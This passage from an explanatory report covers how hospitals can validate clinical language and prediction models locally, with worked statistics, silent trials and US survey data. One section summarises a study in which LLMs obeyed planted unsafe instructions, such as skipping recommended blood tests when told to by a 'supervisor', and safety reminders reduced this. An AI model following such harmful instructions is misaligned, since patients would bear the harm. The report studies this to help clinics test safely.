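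Advice can agree with local guidelines and still be unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a tool that advised clinicians in African primary care. About 99% of its responses agreed with local clinical guidelines, but 7.8% contained a recommendation that reviewers considered potentially harmful, including 2.5% with a major safety concern. A hospital that checked only for agreement with its guidelines would have missed most of the potentially harmful responses.

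Harm also depends on how staff respond to the tool's advice. Of the 115 responses with potentially harmful advice, clinicians appeared to adopt 25 fully and 42 partly. The same error rate could therefore lead to more harm at a clinic where staff are less experienced or have less time to question the tool.

### Unsafe instructions in two kinds of record

An LLM can also do harm by following a bad instruction. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested this in a study that *Communications Medicine* published in September 2026. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, the instructions included one to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload. Some versions presented the request as urgent or as a supervisor's order. The model chose one of four actions, including following the instruction, keeping the recommended tests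 or asking a clinician for help.

The researchers ran 20 open-weight models on 601 cases. Market Business News reports that 501 were synthetic variants of 50 templates and the other 100 came from MIMIC-IV. They also tried three short safety reminders that encouraged the model to verify or escalate a request that conflicted with safety. The researchers ran each combination ten times with the options in random order, which produced more than ten million answers.

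The share of potentially harmful answers fell from 16.6% without a reminder to 10.1% with one, and it fell for 19 of the 20 models. It also fell in both kinds of case, which is reasonable evidence that the benefit of a reminder transfers from invented cases to cases based on real discharge summaries.

The harm rate itself is much harder to transfer to another hospital. It differed between the synthetic and MIMIC cases, and the combined figure mostly describes the synthetic ones, which supplied 83% of the answers if every case had the same number of runs. To illustrate with invented splits, a combined rate of 10.1% could come from 9% on synthetic cases and 15.6% on MIMIC cases, or from 11% and 5.6%. A small error in the rate for synthetic cases would therefore hide a large one in the rate for real records. A hospital could take the study as a good reason to add a reminder, but not as an estimate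 of how often its own model would choose a harmful action.

The study did not compare hospitals. All the real records came from one institution and the other cases were synthetic, so the difference between them could reflect the length of the text, the wording or the choice of scenarios. The cases were also multiple-choice, and a model that picks the safe option from a list may not suggest it when writing freely. The paper describes the work as a proof of concept that doesn't estimate risk in use.

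A safety claim should also cover how consistent a model's answers are across repeated runs. In 80.4% of the groups of ten matched runs, all ten answers fell into the same category, but some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices. If a model makes the harmful choice 10% of the time on a particular case, a tester who runs the case once has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and one who runs it ten times still has a 35% chance.

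### Patient messages on two platforms

Only a few of these experiments used the same general model at two sites. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with messages that patients send to online clinics in China. The task was to sort each message by what the patient wanted, such as a repeat prescription or an explanation of a test result.

The researchers labelled 4,814 messages from one hospital in Guangdong and used 80% of them to train MacBERT, a small language model with about 0.1 billion parameters. They compared it with two LLMs with 7 billion parameters each, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and the medical HuatuoGPT-II. Both LLMs worked zero-shot, with an instruction but no labelled examples. A second test used 497 messages from Haodf, a national consultation website, with no further training.

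| Model | Weighted F1 at the hospital | Weighted F1 on Haodf | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT, trained at the hospital | 0.680 | 0.582 | −9.8 |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 0.585 | 0.389 | −19.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-II, zero-shot | 0.595 | 0.390 | −20.5 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different results, including 0.190 for HuatuoGPT-II on Haodf. The 0.190 is probably a mistake, because the reported confidence interval is 0.349 to 0.431. Xu and colleagues also describe 0.39 as close to random guessing, but random guesses among eight categories would be right only one time in eight.

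The task, the eight categories and their definitions were the same on both platforms, and annotator agreement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance) was 0.88 each time. Different labelling rules are therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

The mix of messages changed, because Haodf's users are more often seeking a first opinion than managing a chronic disease. Weighted F1 depends on this mix because it weights each category's F1 score by how common the category is. At the hospital, MacBERT had an F1 of about 0.94 for prescription renewals but 0.37 for follow-up after a diagnosis. If a tenth of all messages moved from renewals to follow-up and the F1 for each category stayed the same, the weighted score would fall by 5.7 points. Part of the loss could therefore come from a harder mix of messages, and comparing the scores by category would show how much.

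Both LLMs did worse on the second set of messages, even with the same prompt. Neither had been trained on the Guangdong hospital's labels, so they can't have lost accuracy by relying on that hospital's habits. A hospital therefore can't assume that a general model will perform equally well everywhere just because it wasn't trained on one particular hospital's labels.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with MacBERT wasn't equal. MacBERT learned how the annotators separated the categories from thousands of examples, while the LLMs were prompted to choose one of eight category names with no worked examples. A message such as "How should I move my leg after surgery?" could be about follow-up or rehabilitation, and about 9% of the labelled messages expressed more than one need. The annotators had written rules for such cases, and MacBERT could learn them from the labels. The same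 rules applied on Haodf, so what MacBERT had learned about them remained useful there.

### Whether general models transfer better

One could reasonably expect the opposite result. A model trained on one hospital's labels can learn that hospital's templates, as the heart failure model in Boston did with brackets, and lose accuracy where the templates differ. A general model was trained on a far wider range of writing and has no local labels to overfit, so it should lose less accuracy when it moves to another hospital, even if it starts from a lower score. A hospital can also change the model's prompt in minutes, without labelling any notes.

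*Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* offers the best support for this view. It compared Llama 2, without training for the task, with a BERT model trained on notes by epilepsy experts. The trained model did better overall, but the best version of Llama 2 did better on notes by non-experts. The paper suggests that Llama 2 may therefore generalize better. The trained model needed 420 labelled notes to outperform Llama 2. Llama 2's results also varied substantially with the prompt, so its advantage may depend on finding a good one.

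General models can come close to a locally trained one when the answer depends on widely published medical knowledge. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Lang1, a family of models, on records from NYU Langone in New York and internet text. The general model DeepSeek R1 predicted deaths in hospital with a zero-shot ROC AUC of 0.942, which was 0.017 below Lang1's 1-billion-parameter version after training on labelled notes. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because signs of approaching death look much the same in published case reports as in hospital notes. On the other four tasks, which included predicting readmission and insurance denials, no general model scored above 0.711 zero-shot, while the trained Lang1 model scored at least 0.767 on every task.

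Lang1 was trained at NYU but transferred well to MIMIC-III, at least for predicting readmission. Jiang and colleagues tested two versions on MIMIC-III, one trained on NYU's labels and one on MIMIC's own, and their ROC AUCs were within 1.2 points of each other. A general model of the same size scored 2.5 points higher when trained on NYU's labels than on MIMIC's, probably because NYU had more of them.

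The results from two Colombian psychiatric hospitals are similar. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 open-weight LLMs detect mentions of symptoms such as hopelessness or delusions in Spanish notes. Performance was measured by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each concept. At the first hospital, the models scored between 0.2 and 0.6 zero-shot. The best score rose to 0.74 with up to five example phrases in the prompt, and scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 after training on the hospital's notes.

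The trained models scored between 0.02 and 0.16 lower at the second hospital than at the first. Even if the lowest-scoring trained model had the largest loss, it would still score 0.59 there, about as high as the best zero-shot model at the first hospital. Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested the zero-shot models only at the first hospital, so their study can't show whether trained or zero-shot models lose less. The same clinicians labelled the data from both hospitals, and the models only had to find mentions of a symptom, not decide whether the patient currently had it. Finding mentions was also the part that transferred best in the head CT and epilepsy studies.

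The researchers also trained a model on synthetic notes so that they could share it without exposing patients' data. An LLM wrote new sentences around short symptom phrases from the first hospital's records, and the model trained on them reached a macro-F1 of 0.79. The synthetic notes keep the hospital's wording for symptoms but replace its headings and layout, which removes some source-specific features. The researchers didn't deliberately include symptoms that a patient denied or had only in the past, so another hospital would need to check how the model handles those.

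These studies suggest that a model trained for the task at one hospital is often a better choice at the next than a general model, but the evidence is thin. Only Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of model at both sites, and their trained model lost less performance at the new site and scored higher there. But they gave their LLMs only the category names, and the Colombian results suggest that even a few examples in the prompt can help considerably. The general models named in these four studies also date from 2023 to early 2025. A fairer test would give a current model the annotators' written rules and a few examples, then score it at a new hospital on the same notes as a small model trained elsewhere.

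## How to design a local validation

Local validation means testing a model at the site that will use it, on that site's records and in its workflow. A hospital needs to do this to find out how often the model fails on its own notes, whether it has chosen a general LLM or a classifier trained to ignore where notes came from. The order of the steps matters because an early mistake, such as sending the model files in the wrong format, can make every later measurement worthless.

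### Restating the claim and fixing a limit

Hospital B needs to rewrite Hospital A's claim about the fall detector for its own wards, dates and use. A monthly count of falls, for example, would need a different limit from a review of sedatives.

Before anyone sees a result, the hospital should write down the worst performance it will accept, because people easily talk themselves into accepting a disappointing number. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. The clinicians agreed on a target sensitivity of 90% because missing an obstructed kidney would be particularly harmful.

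The hospital also has to allow for chance when it applies the limit. Suppose Hospital B requires a sensitivity of at least 70% and tests the model on 100 true cases. If it accepts any measured value of 70% or more, a model with a real sensitivity of 65% has about a one in six chance of passing. A stricter rule is to accept the model only if the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample) lies above 70%. The model then has to flag at least 79 of 100 cases, or 298 of 400. A smaller test takes less work, but under this rule the hospital will reject more models whose real sensitivity is above 70%.

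### Checking inputs and labels

Kwong's model had a ROC AUC of 0.90 on images held out from the original data, but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing. It classified every new kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100%, and a team that looked only at sensitivity would have missed the failure.

The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the ROC AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the ROC AUC to about 0.85.

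Text can have similar problems. Rozova and colleagues found that some record systems stored triage notes in capitals, and that 6,072 of the Melbourne notes were empty, compared with 62 of the regional ones. An export can also drop line breaks or cut off long notes. Han and colleagues report that when the Mayo Clinic shared its hip-replacement program, the instructions specified the input format and the preprocessing steps. A hospital can run the developer's example notes through its own installation to check that the outputs match, then read a few dozen local notes exactly as the model receives them.

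The test notes should also match what the model will read at the moment of use. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives this advice for prediction models in general. If the fall detector will run as soon as a nurse saves a note, the hospital shouldn't test it on versions that a doctor corrected the next day.

Labellers need a written definition that matches the claim, and they shouldn't see the model's output. In *Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder*, Molina, Fenton and colleagues (2026) had two emergency physicians separately review 302 patients' charts, and a third physician settled the 11 disagreements.

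When a condition is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose a sample of 5,900 notes contains 100 real cases, and the model flags 79 of them. If the labellers wrongly mark 0.2% of the other notes as cases, they add about 12 false cases, which a good model won't flag. The measured sensitivity then drops from 79% to 71% (79/112), although the model has made no extra mistakes. A second reader should therefore recheck the apparent misses. Rechecking only those would favour the model, so the reader should also recheck a random selection of other notes, without knowing which are which.

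### How many notes to label

Sensitivity depends only on the true cases, so its precision depends on how many of them the sample contains. For an expected sensitivity p and a margin of error d, the number of cases needed for a 95% confidence interval is approximately:

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / d)²

The table below uses a sensitivity of 0.79, a prevalence of 1.7% and 20 person-hours of labelling per 1,000 notes, all from the Australian self-harm study.

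| Margin of error | True cases needed | Randomly drawn notes | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percentage points | 100 | 5,900 | 118 |
| 4 percentage points | 400 | 23,500 | 470 |

A sample of 100 cases is too small to reliably detect the drop in sensitivity that occurred at the regional hospital. A standard significance test would distinguish a true sensitivity of 0.73 from 0.79 only about one time in three with 100 cases, compared with about four times in five with 400. A hospital that tests on 100 cases and finds no significant drop therefore has little reason to conclude that sensitivity is unchanged.

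Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting.

Checking calibration can take more data than people expect. Riley, Snell and colleagues simulated tests of a COVID-19 model whose predicted risks were exactly right. Each test used 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the measured risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across simulations. A hospital could easily reject a well-calibrated model based on a sample this small.

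They also give a formula for checking whether a model predicts the right number of cases overall:

N = (1 − π) / (π × SE²)

Here π is the prevalence and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted cases. With a prevalence of 1.7% and an SE of 0.1, N is about 5,800, so the 5,900 notes in the table would also be enough to measure this ratio to within about 20%.

### Choosing notes by their score

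In a random sample, labellers spend most of their time on notes that are obviously not cases. Rozova and colleagues report that their system gave fewer than 3% of notes a probability above 0.1. A hospital can label all the high-scoring notes and only a fraction of the rest. Take an invented year of 30,000 notes at a hospital much like the regional one, with the threshold at 0.32:

| Model's score | Notes | Notes labelled | Cases found | Weight | Estimated cases |
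|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 or higher (flagged) | 520 | 520 | 370 | 1 | 370 |
| 0.10 to 0.32 | 380 | 380 | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Below 0.10 | 29,100 | 2,910 | 7 | 10 | 70 |
| Total | 30,000 | 3,810 | 447 | | 510 |

The labellers read one in ten of the low-scoring notes, so each case they find there counts as ten. The estimated sensitivity is 370/510, or 0.73. Without the weights it would be 370/447, or 0.83, and a hospital that skipped the low-scoring notes would get 370/440, or 0.84. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* also concludes that weights are needed, for studies that select patients by other characteristics. It finds that the bias grows when those characteristics are correlated with the model's predictions, and here the hospital selects notes by the predictions themselves.

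This design takes 76 hours, compared with 118 for a random sample of similar precision. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the seven low-scoring cases, which limits the saving. Since those seven were found in a tenth of the notes, the true total could be from about 28 to 144, and that year's sensitivity could be between 0.63 and 0.79. The hospital can narrow the range only by reading more low-scoring notes.

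PPV takes much less labelling to measure because it requires only flagged notes. A random sample of about 124 flagged notes would estimate a PPV of 0.71 to within 8 percentage points and take about two and a half hours to label.

Even notes with the very lowest scores are not necessarily safe to ignore. Rozova and colleagues describe two missed self-harm notes that had scores of 0.0012 and 0.0002.

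Molina and colleagues' results show how much can depend on a single unflagged record. They tested a rule-based program for detecting opioid use disorder among 70,880 emergency visits in San Francisco. They sampled 201 of the 5,701 visits the program flagged and 101 of the 65,179 it didn't. Physicians found 116 cases among the sampled flagged visits and one among the sampled unflagged visits.

Each unflagged visit in the sample represents about 645 visits, so the weighted estimate of sensitivity is 84% (95% confidence interval, 42% to 97%). Without weights, the estimate would be 116/117, or 99%. A second case among the unflagged visits would have lowered the weighted estimate to about 72%.

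The researchers also tested an LLM, ChatGPT 4.1, on the same sample and found a weighted sensitivity of 81%. Because they had sampled according to the rule-based program's flags, they had to weight every measure for the LLM, including PPV, which needed no weighting for the rule-based program.

### Rare failures and small patient groups

Testers hope to find no cases of some failures, such as an invented drug in a discharge summary. If they read n randomly chosen summaries and find no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). With 300 clean summaries, the limit is about 1%, because if 1% of summaries were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a year could therefore have up to about 100 faulty ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean summaries.

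The rule also shows why reading a small sample of low-scoring notes isn't enough. If labellers had read only 300 of the 29,100 low-scoring notes in the example and found no cases, the full set could contain up to about 290 cases. Sensitivity could then be as low as 370/730, or 0.51.

A safety claim about a particular patient group has to be tested on cases from that group. At the regional Australian hospital, about 1.9% of patients are Indigenous. If self-harm is as common in their notes as in other patients' notes, all ten years of the hospital's notes contain only about 100 cases of self-harm among Indigenous patients. That is just enough to estimate sensitivity to within 8 points. Comparing two groups is less precise, since with 100 cases in each, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity is about 11 points.

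Reported results for small groups can look far more certain than they are. Kwong and colleagues give a sensitivity of 100% for girls in their final test, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. But that test included only six obstructed kidneys in girls, and detecting all six is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%. If a group is too small to test, the hospital could exclude it from the claim and have staff read all of that group's notes.

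A hospital can also test whether a model relies on clues that have little to do with the patient. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a ROC AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared only patients similar in age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched the images on factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the order.

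Hospital B could compare notes that record a fall with notes that don't, where both come from the same ward and use the same template. If the detector can't tell them apart, it has probably learned which wards and templates tend to have falls recorded.

### What unlabelled notes can show

Analysing unlabelled notes takes little work, so a hospital can compare its text with the developer's before labelling anything, and repeat the comparison every month. It can track the share of words outside the model's vocabulary, the frequency of words the model relies on, and the number of notes the model flags.

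Rozova and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure changes in word frequencies, treating values above 0.2 as a substantial shift. In Melbourne, the divergence rose sharply when the pandemic began in early 2020, and sensitivity dipped at about the same time, so the measure was a useful warning there. At the regional hospital, the divergence was high for all ten years, so it couldn't show when the system was performing badly.

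A vocabulary check would have found the errors in only one of the two missed notes with very low scores. That note contained the misspellings "polupharmacy" and "agtiated", which a list of unfamiliar words would have included. In the other, the cleaned-up text was "taken aloe pain killers", where the nurse evidently meant "a lot of". These words are all ordinary, so the list would have missed the error, and someone had to read the note to recognise an overdose.

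### Adjusting the model and testing it again

If sensitivity is too low, the simplest fix is to lower the threshold. In the worked example, lowering it from 0.32 to 0.10 would raise sensitivity from 0.73 to 0.86 (440/510) and reduce PPV from 0.71 to 0.49 (440/900). Staff would need to read about 17 flags a week instead of 10. If the predicted probabilities are consistently too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate them by fitting a correction that brings them closer to the observed frequencies.

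Either repair needs to be tested on new notes, because the hospital chose it to fit notes it had already seen. Han and colleagues refined their rules on notes from 80% of the Michigan patients and tested them on the rest. At Iowa they had only 100 labelled notes, which they split evenly between refinement and testing. The refined rules identified the surgical approach correctly in all 50 test notes, but the 95% confidence interval extended down to 91%. It is therefore sensible to plan for two labelled samples from the start, one for choosing the repair and one for testing it.

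The same applies if a developer has adapted the model to the hospital's unlabelled notes, for example with domain-adversarial training.

### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live records but staff don't see its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists choosing thresholds and testing how the system fits into the workflow among the uses of silent trials. A silent trial can also reveal problems that an export of old notes would hide, such as a note that reaches the model before the nurse has finished it. The regional Australian hospital, with about 31,700 eligible visits a year, would need about ten weeks to collect 100 self-harm cases and about nine months to collect 400.

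Kwong and colleagues discovered the file-format problem in a silent trial. They fixed it, retrained the model with data from that trial, and ran a second trial on new patients, where the ROC AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version. They had set the threshold for a sensitivity of 90%, but the sensitivity was 97% to 99% and the specificity only 52% to 54%. The model missed fewer obstructions than planned, but it wrongly flagged almost half of the kidneys without one.

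A silent trial can't show whether a model helps patients, because nobody acts on its output. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, explain that measured performance can also change once staff act on it. If a model correctly predicts that a patient will fall and a nurse prevents the fall, the prediction counts as a false alarm. To find out whether the alerts reduce falls, a hospital would need to compare patients whose nurses receive them with similar patients whose nurses don't, ideally in a randomised trial.

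For generated text, reviewers can check the drafts during the silent trial, before any doctor relies on them. After launch, the hospital can count how often doctors edit the drafts, but few edits could mean that the drafts are good or that doctors aren't reading them carefully. The human version can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies between staff and an AI system that extracted quality measures from records.

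There is no standard way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 eligible articles from 2015 to 2025, wide variation in their terminology and methods, and no formal guidelines. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project, CANAIRI, is developing guidance.

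### When to test again

Some changes should trigger a new test immediately, because they alter the text, the patients or the model.

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New record system | Input format first, then a full labelled sample |
| New or edited template | Flagged and unflagged notes that use it |
| New model version, prompt or threshold | Every safety property in the claim |
| New ward, note type or patient group | A separate sample from the new source |
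| Sudden change in the number of flags | Notes from before and after the change |
| No known change for a year | A new random or score-based sample |

After a model update, the hospital can save labour by running the old and new versions on the same stored notes and reading only the notes where they disagree. If they disagree on 120 notes, reading those 120 shows how many true cases the new version gains and loses, because the other notes don't affect the difference. This review doesn't show how many cases both versions miss, so the hospital still needs to read a full sample from time to time.

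The hospital in the worked example has about 130 flagged notes per quarter. Labelling them all would take under three hours and give the PPV to within 8 points. Sensitivity is harder to track because labellers would have to read all 7,500 notes from the quarter to get a similar margin of error. They would find only about 128 cases, which would give sensitivity to within about 8 points. Testing sensitivity annually is probably more realistic.

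Monitoring needs to include calibration, because a model can keep ranking patients well while its probabilities become badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. In British and Irish data, its predicted death rate rose from 5.6% at the start of 2001 to 2011 to 7.6% at the end, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its ROC AUC showed no consistent decline over the same period.

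### Whether local tests should replace external ones

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that hospitals should stop treating a test at one or a few outside sites as proof that a model is safe. Researchers often choose those sites because their data are available, and the results can't show how staff elsewhere will respond to the model. The paper proposes recurring local validation, which means testing a model before every local deployment and repeatedly afterward. It also argues that some models shouldn't work equally well everywhere. Patients and care differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that the authors would question how a readmission model could do equally well in all three.

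Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever fully validated, and they also recommend testing a model locally before use and monitoring it afterwards. But they want more external validation, across many sites, because variation between sites is useful information. One COVID-19 model, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, had an average ROC AUC of 0.77. At a new site, the AUC was expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths between 0.23 and 1.89 times the number predicted. The range for deaths gives a hospital good reason to check calibration before using the model's probabilities.

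The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the value of outside tests, and more recent papers tend to keep both outside and local tests. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool used beyond the site where it was developed, but says researchers must repeat it as populations and care change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching tests to the intended use, so a model for one institution mainly needs local tests, including a silent trial, while a model for many needs tests across institutions.

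Youssef and colleagues' proposal for recurring local validation seems right for clinical text models. External results can help a hospital choose which models to try and anticipate what might go wrong, but only a local test can establish the miss rate on its own notes. They also suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent trial, but the hospital would then need fresh notes for another test.

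### Hospitals too small to test alone

The strongest practical objection to local validation is that many hospitals lack the resources for it. A hospital with 5,000 emergency visits a year and a self-harm prevalence of 1.7% has 85 cases a year. Labelling all of a year's notes would take 100 hours and still yield fewer than 100 cases. Rozova and colleagues add that people with the right training may be scarce in regional and remote areas.

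Hospitals can share much of the work. In the hip-replacement study, three health systems used a common program and definitions, each on its own notes. In Australia, one team labelled the self-harm notes from both hospitals, which belong to a state monitoring system of eight hospitals.

If eight hospitals each contributed 50 cases, the combined 400 would be enough to estimate their average sensitivity to within about 4 points. But the average could hide a failure at one hospital. If sensitivity were 0.79 at seven hospitals and 0.50 at the eighth, the average would be 0.75, which 400 cases couldn't reliably distinguish from 0.79.

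The hospitals should share the labelling team, the written definitions and the software, but report each site's results separately. With 50 cases, each hospital's estimate has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points, which is small enough to detect a drop to 0.50 but not to 0.70.

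## What hospitals do and what rules require

Most American hospitals that use predictive models report testing at least some of them on local data. These surveys provide much less information about how well the hospitals test, and almost none about tools that write text. Few laws require a hospital to measure a model's errors on its own patients.

### What national surveys count as local testing

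The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys US hospitals every year about their computer systems, and Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs* (2025). According to a summary from the University of Minnesota, about 65% of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models. It reports that 61% evaluated their models for accuracy, but only 44% for bias.

Some of the other 39% probably did test models for accuracy. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the answers to the same survey. Among hospitals with predictive models, 63% had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and another 17% had tested some or a few. For bias, 44% had tested all or most of their models, so Nong's percentages seem to leave out hospitals that tested only some.

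Chang and colleagues also give figures for 2024:

| Evaluation on local data | All or most models | Some or few models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

If these percentages share a denominator, as they seem to, only 3% to 5% of hospitals reported doing no evaluation. Far more didn't know, even though the AHA asks that the survey be answered by the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer.

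Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models carried out all three kinds of evaluation for most or all of those models. Another 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models, although some may have evaluated a few.

The survey question is also imprecise. Hospitals report what share of their models they have evaluated with data "from your hospital or health system", so a test at a sister hospital counts. The smallest hospital in the New York readmission study, where the model did barely better than chance, could truthfully have reported evaluating its accuracy because the model was tested at the largest hospital. A check on 50 patients also counts the same as one on 5,000, and the answers don't distinguish models that use notes from models that use vital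 signs.

About half of the hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to match all US hospitals on characteristics such as size and ownership, but weighting can't correct the results if hospitals that test more were more willing to respond.

Local testing is much less common at independent hospitals. Chang and colleagues report that 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems tested all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Among independent hospitals the share was 41%, compared with 44% the year before. The share was also lower at critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, at 59% compared with 74% for other hospitals. These hospitals often have too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely, so some of the tests they report may be weak.

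Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports Nong's finding that hospitals that built their own models tested locally more often than hospitals that used models from their records vendor. A bought model probably needs local testing more, because its developer is less likely to have built it on the hospital's own data.

### Tools that write text have spread faster than evidence about them

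In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI built into their record system. The share rose to 61% in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Including tools that run outside the record system, 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with 69% for predictive AI.

Most of these tools are clinical text models. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals used AI to draft notes from recorded consultations, 45% to suggest billing codes from the chart, 34% to write discharge summaries and 33% to summarise charts for nursing handovers. Two-thirds of the hospitals that used AI for discharge summaries relied only on their record vendor's tool.

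The paper doesn't report how many hospitals tested these tools on their own patients, and the AHA's 2024 question about evaluation covered only predictive models. As a result, neither survey gives a national estimate of how many hospitals check generated notes for omissions and fabrications.

Experience with predictive models is a poor proxy for that figure, because a team that can compare sepsis scores with diagnoses may not know how to find a drug missing from a summary. Some hospitals lack even that experience. Everson and colleagues found that, among hospitals that did none of the three kinds of evaluation for most of their predictive models, 28% already had generative AI in their record system.

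### What health system leaders mean by validation

In a much smaller survey, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC (a Pittsburgh health system) and the firm KLAS Research interviewed 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026 about how they test AI. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports that 93% of their organisations had deployed AI from outside suppliers, and 92% of those had evaluated it.

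Only 44% had a dedicated platform or environment for testing, which Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports as 11 of 25. Even if those 25 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%, and leaders who agree to an interview about AI may not be typical.

The answers about methods are more useful than the percentages because leaders meant different things by validation. Some meant checking that a workflow ran properly, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and clinical safety over time. Organisations' methods included formal test cases run with the vendor, limited pilots, and comparisons of the AI's output with a person's. A hospital could therefore truthfully say that it had validated a summary tool after checking only that drafts appeared in the right window.

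Comparing the output with a person's work comes closest to a test on labelled notes. Some leaders told the interviewers that testing is difficult when the AI is built into a vendor's platform, or when they can't easily run it on their own data. Ten respondents also named unstructured clinical data, which includes notes, as an obstacle (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*).

UPMC has a commercial interest in AI testing. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) presents the survey results alongside Ahavi, UPMC's platform for testing AI. UPMC Enterprises' *Infrastructure for Trustworthy AI* describes how outside developers can test their algorithms on Ahavi. This interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the lack of a platform as proof that a hospital can't test. Measuring PPV takes little more than a written definition, a spreadsheet and a few hours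 of reading.

### When the vendor supplies the test

Most of the leaders test AI with tools built into their record system or supplied by a vendor. One is a software suite that Epic released in 2024. Epic supplies the record system at 53% of US hospitals, so its choices about testing affect much of the country.

The suite combines a model's outputs with local outcomes and shows the results on a dashboard, broken down by age, sex, race and other characteristics. Seth Hain, a senior vice president at Epic, told Fierce Healthcare that preparing and matching the data is the slowest part of validation, and the software automates it. Open Minds' *Epic Releases Open-Source AI Validation Tool For Health Systems* reports that the suite is free and also works with other companies' record systems. Hospitals can use it for models they built themselves or bought elsewhere.

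Automation helps most when the outcome is recorded as a coded field, such as a death or a readmission. For many text models, the true answer exists only in the notes, so someone still needs to read them. A dashboard that checked the Australian self-harm system against diagnosis codes, for example, would count many correct flags as false alarms, because the codes miss most cases.

A vendor that supplies both the model and the test also has a conflict of interest. The vendor can influence which outcome counts as correct, how the software treats missing data and which measure appears first. For example, a dashboard that showed ROC AUC first would have hidden the Australian system's extra misses at the regional hospital.

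A conflict of interest isn't evidence that a test is biased, and open code lets outsiders inspect the calculations. Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) reported that Duke Health and University of Wisconsin Health would use the suite in a study of local testing. A hospital can protect itself by setting its limit before opening the dashboard, having its own staff label the notes, and recalculating sensitivity from the raw scores.

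Independent laboratories are another option. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, described a programme for certifying them in *Building Trust in Health AI*. Certified laboratories would have to be free of commercial conflicts of interest and would publish their results. This would remove the vendor's influence over the test, but the laboratory would be testing models on data from other hospitals' patients. Christopher Longhurst, chief medical officer at UC San Diego Health, told Fierce Healthcare that national laboratories are "necessary but not sufficient", because each health system also has to monitor how models perform on its own patients.

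### US certification rules now ask less of developers

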